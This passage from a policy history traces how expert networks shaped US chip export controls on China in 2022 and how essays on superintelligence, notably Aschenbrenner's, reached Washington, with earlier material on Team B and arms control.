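Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates. The Senate committee rejected a press report that the team had turned them around "180 degrees", and Garthoff attributes the later changes mostly to new evidence. The team had more effect outside the agencies. Somebody leaked its main conclusions within weeks. In November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, Nitze and others launched the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that warned of a Soviet drive for dominance and opposed the next arms treaty. Pipes and several other Team B members joined. Moynihan, who thought the greatest power was "the ability to define what others will take to be knowledge", wrote in February 1978 that the team's central idea had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy".

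Ronald Reagan joined the committee's board in 1979 and, as president, gave posts to dozens of its members, including Pipes, who served on the National Security Council staff. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, a 1993 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the outsiders of the 1970s contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. The outsiders probably made the build-up easier to justify. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more to end détente than any report could have, and Carter had begun to raise military spending before Reagan took office. Reagan presumably hired so many of the committee's members because he already agreed with them.

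The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived after the arms controllers lost the argument in Washington. Reagan did not withdraw from it, although he announced a huge missile defence programme in 1983. The United States remained a party until 2002, long after most senior officials had stopped believing the theory behind it. An agreement that has its own rules and staff, and that opponents must publicly withdraw from, can evidently outlast the ideas that produced it.

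### The use of this history for AI

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, disputes the assumption that an AI arms race is inevitable and draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. He argues that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised epistemic communities can catalyse arms control. His third lesson is that accidents in complex systems can't be fully designed out, so "meaningful human control" over AI weapons is largely inadequate as a safeguard.

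Adler's study supports the second lesson, with conditions. The American experts had colleagues inside the Pentagon, a rival that had recently caught up, and Soviet counterparts whose own government would listen to them. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University, finds something similar in nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s. Contacts scientists had made before the Cold War ended were among the main reasons for the early successes, but the experts' influence faded as the Russian scientists lost resources. Meetings between AI experts may therefore be worth holding well before either government wants an agreement, though the meetings would not make the governments want one.

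Missile defences were also convenient for the arms controllers of 1972 to limit. They needed enormous radars that took years to build and that the other side could photograph from space. Negotiators could agree on a number of sites and interceptors and expect to notice a violation, as the Americans eventually did at Krasnoyarsk. An AI model can run in an ordinary data centre, and a satellite photograph of the building doesn't show whether the model is being used to plan a military attack or for routine commercial work.

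## The 2022 US controls on chip exports to China

AI chips are easier to monitor and control than the models that run on them, because chips are physical goods and only a few companies can make the best ones. On 7 October 2022, the US government used this to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Several of the officials who designed the policy had argued for chip controls a year or two earlier, at a think tank and a congressional commission. Researchers can therefore trace the idea from published papers to binding rules more closely than in any other AI case. But the rules went well beyond the papers, and the government had begun restricting Chinese technology companies before most of these officials took office.

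### Why chips?

The argument for the controls starts with the role of computing power, or *compute*, in AI development. Developers train a modern AI model by running an enormous number of calculations over a body of data, and models have generally become more capable as developers have used more compute. A government can restrict chip exports because chips have to cross a border, but it can do little to keep a rival from getting algorithms, which researchers publish, or data, which is easy to copy.

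Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. The most precise machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Older immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through water, can still produce fairly advanced chips. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, 2021) examined which points in this chain gave the United States and its allies the most leverage. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) called these points chokepoints, meaning inputs that China needed for advanced chips and could buy only from those countries.

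If those suppliers refused to sell, China would have to develop the missing inputs itself. Khan thought this would be extremely hard for any country, including the United States, because the supply chain has more than 1,000 steps. China was giving its chip industry about $15 billion a year, but only 8 per cent of an early round of subsidies had gone to equipment and materials. Its factories could make small numbers of "14-nanometre" chips, three generations behind the leaders. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who later led much of the policy from the White House, described the advantage as temporary. The controls could preserve it only until China learned to make the technology.

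Analysts still disagree about whether denying chips to a rival slows it down. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces a fraction of what the American-led industry does, and concludes that Chinese laboratories lack the compute to serve their models to the world. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the controls failed because DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model in January 2025, either did not need the banned chips or obtained them anyway. That conclusion is too strong. The controls could slow Chinese developers without stopping them, because a company that has to smuggle or stockpile chips will usually have fewer of them and pay more.

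### The commission and the think tank

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to study how AI could strengthen American security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and several other commissioners also came from technology companies. In its final report of about 750 pages, published in March 2021, the commission recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. It also recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, some of which stood to gain from both.

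NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended fairly restrained export controls. The commission thought controls on algorithms would probably fail because so many people already had the algorithms. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could damage the American industry enough to leave the country less competitive overall. It preferred to restrict a few machines that only the United States and close allies could supply. It proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all refuse to sell China EUV and immersion lithography equipment, to keep China two generations behind in chipmaking.

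The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Khan worked, opened at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and has a particular interest in global catastrophes. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and run a research agency for American intelligence. He was also an NSCAI commissioner. CSET and the commission published their advice within two months of each other, and both recommended denying China the same two kinds of lithography machine. Because Matheny belonged to both, their recommendations can hardly be treated as independent.

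This circle nearly met Haas's criteria for an epistemic community. Its members agreed on what caused AI progress and on which goods a government could withhold, and they wanted the same policy. They could also test part of their argument, since it is public knowledge who sells lithography machines, but they had no comparable way to test how much military power a country would lose without those machines.

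### From the papers to the White House

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, gives the fullest account of what happened next. By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, all from CSET, had joined the Biden administration, along with Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI. They took posts at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, and at the White House science office. Matheny held three posts at once, including deputy assistant to the president for national security, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024).

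They had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. Chhabra won the cooperation of the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and several former officials called him a key architect of the policy. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra's group took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. He asked his staff to keep them narrow, with phrases like "use a scalpel", but told them to "go for the jugular" in economic competition with China more broadly.

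As with McNamara's hiring of RAND economists, the new administration may already have settled on its policy when it chose these people. Sullivan had co-written an essay in 2019 declaring the era of engagement with China over. An instruction to start work on controls during the transition suggests that the administration's leaders wanted such a policy and picked people who could design it. The experts still mattered, because an administration can compete with China over technology in many ways, and these officials arrived with a list of machines, the names of the companies that made them and an idea of which governments to call.

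Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government in thinking through such policies. Allen knows the subject well but isn't a detached observer. When CSIS (2024) hosted Buchanan for a public conversation with Allen, the introduction described both as early believers in AI's importance and praised the "fabulous" paper Buchanan had written for policymakers. The officials' own accounts of when they started work and when Biden approved the plan are better evidence than such praise.

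### Sullivan's speech

On 16 September 2022, Sullivan spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

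The difference between these standards grows with time. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the one before. A country that can always buy chips two generations old will always have a quarter of the leader's speed. If officials instead set a fixed maximum speed, the country starts with a quarter of the leader's speed but has only a sixteenth two generations later. The October rules set fixed limits.

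Sullivan's old standard was close to the one that the NSCAI, his hosts' predecessor, had recommended eighteen months earlier. According to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, the commission wanted to write into policy what regulators had long done in practice, which was to keep China's chip industry two generations behind. Sullivan accepted the commission's view of why chips mattered but dropped the two-generation limit.

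Sullivan also said that the severe technology restrictions Washington and its allies had just imposed on Russia over the war in Ukraine showed that export controls could wear down an adversary's abilities over time as well as protect American secrets. The plans for China may, in turn, have influenced the controls on Russia. According to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States should not use against Russia the legal device it was already planning to use against China.

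### How the rules differed from the papers

The government had already acted in August, when it privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its two best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. The full policy followed on 7 October. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls set out several restrictions that worked together:

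1. Anyone selling chips above a set performance level to a buyer in China needed a licence, and officials would normally refuse it.
2. Sellers also needed a licence for goods destined for Chinese supercomputers or for factories making advanced chips.
3. Americans could not help such factories without a licence, even if the goods involved were not American.
4. The *foreign direct product rule* extended many of the limits to goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC, for example, could not make a banned chip in Taiwan and ship it to China.

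Khan's policy paper and the NSCAI's report had recommended something different in several respects.

| | Khan, January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 | Rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Deny EUV and immersion machines | Deny both, together with the Netherlands and Japan | A gap remained for immersion machines |
| Advanced AI chips | Allow peaceful commercial sales, restrict military and abusive uses | Bar their use in mass surveillance and require reports of sales | Presume denial for buyers throughout China |
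| Allies | Act together, and avoid acting alone where others can supply the goods | Align policy with allies | Imposed by the United States alone |

The rules restricted lithography less than the papers had asked. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese chipmakers are acquiring immersion machines and adapting them to make advanced chips, which the 2022 controls did not prevent. ASML and its Japanese competitors make these machines, so the rules probably fell short because Washington could do little before the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed.

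The rules on AI chips went far beyond Khan's proposals. Khan wanted to deny China chipmaking equipment so that it would have to keep importing chips, which would let the United States and its allies influence how China used them. The government would watch for sales to the army, supercomputing centres and surveillance programmes, but let ordinary companies buy. Refusing to sell the best chips to anyone in China gives up much of that influence and guarantees customers for any Chinese company that learns to make a substitute. The Wire China fairly summarises CSET's reports as calling for tighter control of both chips and chipmaking equipment, but omits how selective Khan wanted the chip controls to be.

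The papers had already identified the weakness of selective controls. The NSCAI conceded that controls based on how a buyer uses a product would not stop a determined adversary, and recommended them mainly to keep American companies out of human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its commercial and defence industries, to explain the new limits on help from Americans. If Americans cannot tell whether a Chinese factory is working for the army, a rule that applies only when they know will not restrain them much. The same reasoning leads easily to a ban on sales to everyone, although the published papers had not taken it that far.

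One technical threshold in the controls may reflect the NSCAI's report, but the match is weaker evidence of influence than the careers of the people involved. The commission wanted to deny China machines able to make chips at 16 nanometres and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the threshold for factories making logic chips as 16 or 14 nanometres, with a particular transistor design. The industry adopted a new type of transistor at about that size, so any competent engineer might have chosen the same threshold.

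The government also ignored the NSCAI's advice to let outside technical experts and industry comment before new controls took effect. The bureau cited the urgency of countering China's actions and invited comments afterwards. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* (2023) called acting without allies a risky gamble. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, described acting alone as a down payment that would show allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. By the end of January 2023, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow, at least in part. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan had put up with the lost sales because it could not accept a conflict with the United States.

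### Would the controls have come anyway?

The United States had blocked some Chinese computing projects years before anyone at CSET wrote about chips. In February 2015, under President Barack Obama, the Commerce Department restricted sales to four Chinese institutions because it believed their supercomputers were helping to design nuclear weapons. The October 2022 rules tightened the terms for those four and 24 other listed organisations. Concern about nuclear simulations and hypersonic missiles gave the government a reason to restrict powerful chips even if it had no theory of AI.

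Donald Trump's first administration then turned to China's technology companies. Its 2017 security strategy treated China's economic rise as a military threat, according to Phenomenal World. In 2019 it blocked American sales to Huawei, but the measure worked badly. The law covered goods leaving the United States, while companies such as TSMC made American-designed chips abroad (Bown, *The Missing Chips*, 2021). In 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule to close that gap. They also restricted sales to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China. Jake Sullivan credits Trump with pioneering this kind of restriction (*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, The Wire China, 2026).

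McGuire similarly told The Wire China that analysts had found a chokepoint, and that the Trump administration had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it. The framework reached officials who had recently learned how to carry it out. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready when the politics became favourable. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, though Republicans wanted them to go further. In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused the export control office of too often putting the interests of individual companies before national security.

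However, political pressure alone had produced little on AI. In 2018, Congress required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls. According to the NSCAI, the department had not named one by March 2021, despite complaints from both parties. The commission partly blamed a shortage of technical staff. Members of Congress could demand action against China without knowing which machine or chip to restrict, so people who did know had a chance to shape the controls.

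Events in 2022 explain the timing of the controls better than the decision to impose them. Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100 chip, and officials wanted the rules in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" and made the work more urgent, but Biden had approved the controls months earlier.

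Without CSET and the commission, the United States would probably still have blacklisted more Chinese chipmakers and pressed the Dutch about ASML. It seems less likely that it would have limited AI chips for the whole of China, because earlier administrations had targeted particular companies and laboratories. Such a limit makes most sense to officials who believe that compute determines progress in AI, whoever owns the data centre. Yet the published papers were more cautious about this limit than about any other measure, so the experts seem to have had more influence as officials than as authors.

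### Military AI and AGI

Officials publicly justified the rules by pointing to what China was already doing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Chinese government was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. The bureau also noted China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. It did not mention AGI in this explanation, and neither did Sullivan in his September speech, in which he listed AI with microelectronics and quantum computing.

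Part of the rules supports the official account. The bureau defined a supercomputer mainly by its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that engineers use to simulate explosions and airflow. AI developers mostly train models at much lower precision, so this definition was written with weapons laboratories in mind.

Later accounts give AGI a larger role. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes Biden's policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. In the paper's version, once AI systems take over AI research, the leader's advantage compounds until it can disable any opponent's defences. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the October controls to a shift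 in 2021 and 2022 from general concern about the misuse of advanced AI to fear that China might reach AGI first.

The dates make this hard to establish. Transformer itself says that key members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release, which came almost two months after the rules. Matheny had almost certainly met the idea of a decisive strategic advantage much earlier, since he had worked at the Oxford institute directed by Nick Bostrom, who popularised the term. But Matheny had left the White House by the time the rules appeared, and even if he believed in the idea, that would not show that it drove the policy.

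Sullivan's recollection falls between the two accounts. He told The Wire China in 2026 that even before ChatGPT the administration had been convinced that AI "was going to transform basically everything" and that compute was central to leading in it. He stressed national security uses and did not mention AGI. He was speaking after several years of rapid progress in AI, when remembering that he had foreseen it would reflect well on him.

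The scope of the rules is consistent with concern about either AGI or weapons. A government worried about AGI would want to restrict every Chinese laboratory, including a start-up with no military customers, but so would a government worried only about weapons if it believed the start-up's work would end up with the army. The safest reading is that military AI and weapons design were real reasons for the 2022 rules, and that some of the people who wrote them also expected AI to become far more powerful. By January 2025, when the administration issued new rules on chip sales worldwide, supporters were making the AGI argument openly. Allen told TIME that it mattered a lot for the United States to "get there" before China.

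### One funder and many posts

Open Philanthropy, CSET's first major funder, also backed the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which recruits people with technical knowledge and supports them while they work for about a year in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. Congressional offices have few technical staff, so a fellow who costs the office nothing and understands how AI models work can quickly become the one who drafts hearing questions. Horizon began in 2022, so its fellows could not have planned rules that Biden approved early that year. They matter for the later period, when Congress and the agencies began to write AI policy in earnest.

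The foundation also supported RAND. Matheny left the White House in mid-2022 to become RAND's president. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Two months later the journalist Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND staff had helped draft the order and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Like the chip controls, the reporting requirement treats compute as a measure of how dangerous a model might be.

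Critics objected that a single donor, Open Philanthropy, had paid for both the think tanks that wrote the proposals and some of the staff who received them. In their view, this drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination and fraud, and could help leading AI companies by burdening their smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to one of those companies, OpenAI, and its own co-founder and former chief executive later joined another, Anthropic. Horizon replied that it did not place fellows to promote particular policies, and RAND said that sharing its expertise with policymakers was part of its purpose.

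Both replies are reasonable, but they don't answer the whole objection. A fellowship can leave its fellows free to think what they like and still change the debate by choosing whom to recruit and what expertise to look for. But the funding did not produce a single view on China. Transformer published an article that criticises the race narrative and lists CSET and RAND among the organisations that shaped Biden's policy. It discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also supports the centre where the article's author works. Readers might expect such an outlet to go easy on the foundation, which makes its criticism more credible, but it may still have left things out. The arrangement also shows how hard it has become to find a well-informed account of this network from outside it.

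Open Philanthropy's money would not have been enough on its own to bring about the chip controls, because Nvidia and the American makers of chip equipment had far more at stake financially and lobbied hard against them. According to a former Commerce official, Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have done better by arguing about where to draw it. The foundation mainly helped by funding several years of work on a subject that few officials understood, before most of them knew they would need it.

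### Which options disappeared

Selling China a slightly weaker AI chip soon became hard to defend inside the administration. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rules by designing two chips that stayed within the limits, the A800 and H800. In 2023 Commerce proposed letting the company sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800. The White House and the other three departments involved refused, according to The Wire China, and that October the government banned both modified chips. More rules followed in 2024 on memory chips and manufacturing equipment, and the global rules of January 2025 ran to more than 200 pages. Once the aim was the largest possible lead, officials treated each product the rules still allowed as a gap to close. CSIS's *Seismic Shift* called the objectives an unprecedented departure from the principles of an integrated global economy.

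The government also stopped treating the controls as something to trade. Khan's paper had suggested offering to relax export controls in return for cuts in China's chip subsidies. In 2025 Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them "should not be up for negotiation". This change of attitude limited what American diplomats could offer while Biden was in office, but a later president could reverse it. Trump did so in December 2025, when he agreed to license sales of a powerful Nvidia chip, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*.

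The effect was clearest in Geneva in May 2024, when the two governments held their first official talks on AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. The meeting made no meaningful progress. The United States rejected any "chips for safety" deal, which would have meant easing the controls in return for Chinese promises of stronger safety measures.

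Singer, who organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, thinks this was the right decision. There was a good case for it, because the United States could have checked that chips had arrived far more easily than China could have proved that its laboratories were being careful. The controls were only one obstacle. In Singer's view, China took the most extreme risks less seriously then than it did by 2026, so its government might have sent the same delegation without the controls. But the controls gave Chinese diplomats an obvious first demand, which the Americans had already decided to refuse.

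Despite the chip controls, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "the lowest of low hanging fruit", but it had taken a year to negotiate.

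## Essays on superintelligence and their readers in Washington, 2024 and 2025

The ideas behind the chip controls circulated for years in a think tank and a commission before they became rules. By 2024, people who worked in or near AI companies were also addressing the government directly, in long essays posted publicly online. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States had to build superintelligence before China. That October Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies build a lead together. In March 2025 Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a bid for such a lead would provoke sabotage, and a month later "AI 2027" described how a race could end in human extinction. These writers give conflicting advice, but they all think superintelligence could be only years away and expect it to settle the balance of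 power.

### From trendlines to "The Project"

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He blamed a memo he had written criticising the company's defences against foreign spies, but OpenAI denied the connection, according to Goldman's 2025 profile of him in *Fortune*. Two months later he published a 165-page series of essays.

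In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because of recent trends in AI development. He compared the ability of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model to a preschooler's and that of GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student's. Training compute was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms had the effect of another threefold increase, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Developers were also turning chatbots into agents that could carry out tasks on their own.

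After that, progress would speed up, because companies could put hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI to work on AI research. Aschenbrenner thought the copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a 100,000-fold improvement, which he expected to produce superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner makes his strategic argument in a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and 3,000 tanks. He reasoned that if superintelligence compressed a century of military research into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could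 be just as decisive.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about a contest with a country that has them. Aschenbrenner saw this problem and argued that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. He expected better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. The case for racing depends most on this part of his argument, which also has the least evidence behind it.

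He was more careful about China than many of his readers. He claimed only that China could compete "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI, not that it was already racing to build it. He thought Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, and in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China lacked the best algorithms, but American laboratories were so badly protected that its spies could steal them. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese government's intentions and that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort anyway.

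Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty as fanciful. He argued that Cold War agreements could last because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a secret crash programme could give either side that lead, and each would fear that the other had started one. He instead wanted the democracies to get about two years ahead. They could then spend some of the lead on safety, for example by delaying a dangerous training run for six months, and offer China a share of the benefits once it was clear that China could not win. But he also expected the trailing country to have a strong incentive to attack the leader's computing clusters before it was too late. If he was right, the two-year lead he considered safest could also provoke such an attack.

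In *IV. The Project*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the AI companies and cloud providers to work with the government much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon, rather than be nationalised outright. Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He argued that private companies could not keep out Chinese spies and should not command a weapon comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He also did not trust start-ups under commercial pressure to decide when to slow down.

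Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", but in the same chapter he called the project the only sane option, so he was also recommending it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply posted online, accepts his premises about scale and military importance as plausible but disputes that a government takeover must follow.

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have done much better than his political ones. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that his timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. By May 2026, however, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's review, found that most of his predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or stayed on track. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions on the project, and the government had loosened export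 controls. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right about the government.

### The essay's readers

Goldman writes that founders and investors shared the essay urgently and that policymakers and national security officials passed it around. Ivanka Trump, whose father had been president and would be again, praised it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought it was the document "some general or national security person" would read and decide to act on. But Goldman, who spoke to more than a dozen people, names no official who read it and decided to act.

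Goldman compares Aschenbrenner's essay with the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which George Kennan warned Washington about Soviet intentions. Kennan was a serving diplomat writing to his own department, so his influence is much easier to trace. Aschenbrenner's argument could have reached an official through a colleague, a podcast or a dinner with an investor, leaving little record.

Aschenbrenner's ideas were also already circulating in the AI industry. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that he had packaged the common wisdom inside the leading laboratories well. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) similarly recommended the essay as a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a Manhattan Project for superintelligence might work, reports that people in the industry had discussed the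 idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wide audience. An official who used the phrase "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in late 2024 might therefore have picked it up from any of dozens of people.

One commenter in an online discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, guessed that Ivanka Trump's endorsement might have mattered more than any commission, reasoning that her father sees the world in terms of personal loyalty. If so, it would be a good example of an elite endorser carrying an argument to a decision-maker, but there is no public evidence that she passed the argument on to him or that it changed anything he did.

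### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. It published its annual report on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The first of ten key recommendations in *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

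The commission recommended that Congress authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defence give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The commission did not specify an amount of money or say how the government would keep such a system under control.

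It defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than human capabilities" across all cognitive domains, and added that AGI would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. A system that only matched human capabilities would meet the first part but not the second, so Congress could not have told when the programme had succeeded.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, explained the urgency by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). Helberg stated as fact what Aschenbrenner had only said might happen.

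The commission's published evidence does not support him. Its analysis of Chinese AI in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) never mentions a Chinese AGI programme. It cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, an initiative to spread AI through the economy, and more than $150 billion of state-led investment in chips since 2014. It also cites a study of almost 2,000 Chinese army contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to involve AI, most often for autonomous vehicles. This evidence shows that China wanted a strong AI industry and a modern army, as it had for years.

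Some evidence suggests that China was poorly placed to race. American and Chinese industry figures estimated that Chinese companies were one or two years behind. The head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Chinese regulators also expected developers to test each model's political safety with at least 20,000 questions.

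On the public evidence, Helberg's claim fits the definition of threat inflation, though the commissioners received classified briefings and may have known more than they could print. The chapter also contains elementary mistakes, such as naming a model "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describing OpenAI as a model rather than a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter, but they don't make the recommendation wrong.

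Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. Palantir might well have gained from a large government AI programme, but Helberg had warned about Chinese technology for years and probably believed what he said.

It is plausible, but only inferred, that the commission got the idea from Aschenbrenner's essay. The timing allows it, because the commission's report was current to October 2024, four months after the essay appeared. But the commission had already held its hearing on the subject in February, with an opening statement by Helberg, as the transcript of *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024) shows. The shared comparison to the Manhattan Project is weak evidence, since it is the obvious one for any large secret technology programme. The recommendation also omits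 the most distinctive parts of the essay, the merger of laboratories and the move to a secure site.

Congress did not create the programme. A commission of this kind can put an idea on the official record but cannot spend money. In 2025 the government was more willing to use the proposal's name than to adopt its content.

### The Genesis Mission

Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, compared AI to the Manhattan Project within weeks of taking office, and in May 2025 his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" on social media. These comparisons are limited evidence of the essay's influence. The Department of Energy descends from the Manhattan Project, runs Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and other laboratories that the project founded, and wanted a large role in AI, so its officials had reason to make the comparison whether or not they had read anything about superintelligence.

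On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, where researchers would train AI models for science and build agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

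| | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | The commission, November 2024 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Superintelligence before China | AGI, acquired in a race | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | AI and cloud companies in a joint venture with the government | Companies under long government contracts | National laboratories, with companies as partners |
| Money | Trillions of dollars from Congress | Unspecified | No new money in the order |
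| Secrecy | Researchers isolated at a secure site | Not covered in the recommendation | Security rules for data and outside partners |
| Controlling superintelligence | A main reason for the project | Not covered in the recommendation | Not an aim |

The Genesis Mission uses AI as a tool for science, whereas the other two proposals were to build AGI itself. It left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in charge of their own models and did not ask them to merge or slow down. The order opens by describing a race for global technology dominance, so it keeps the race framing but not the AGI programme.

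A modest programme could grow. The laboratories have secure sites, electricity and experience of secret work, and a later government that wanted an AGI project would probably start there. Many government research programmes begin with small sums and stay small, so the fact that the Manhattan Project began with a committee and $6,000 is only weak evidence that this one would grow.

### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

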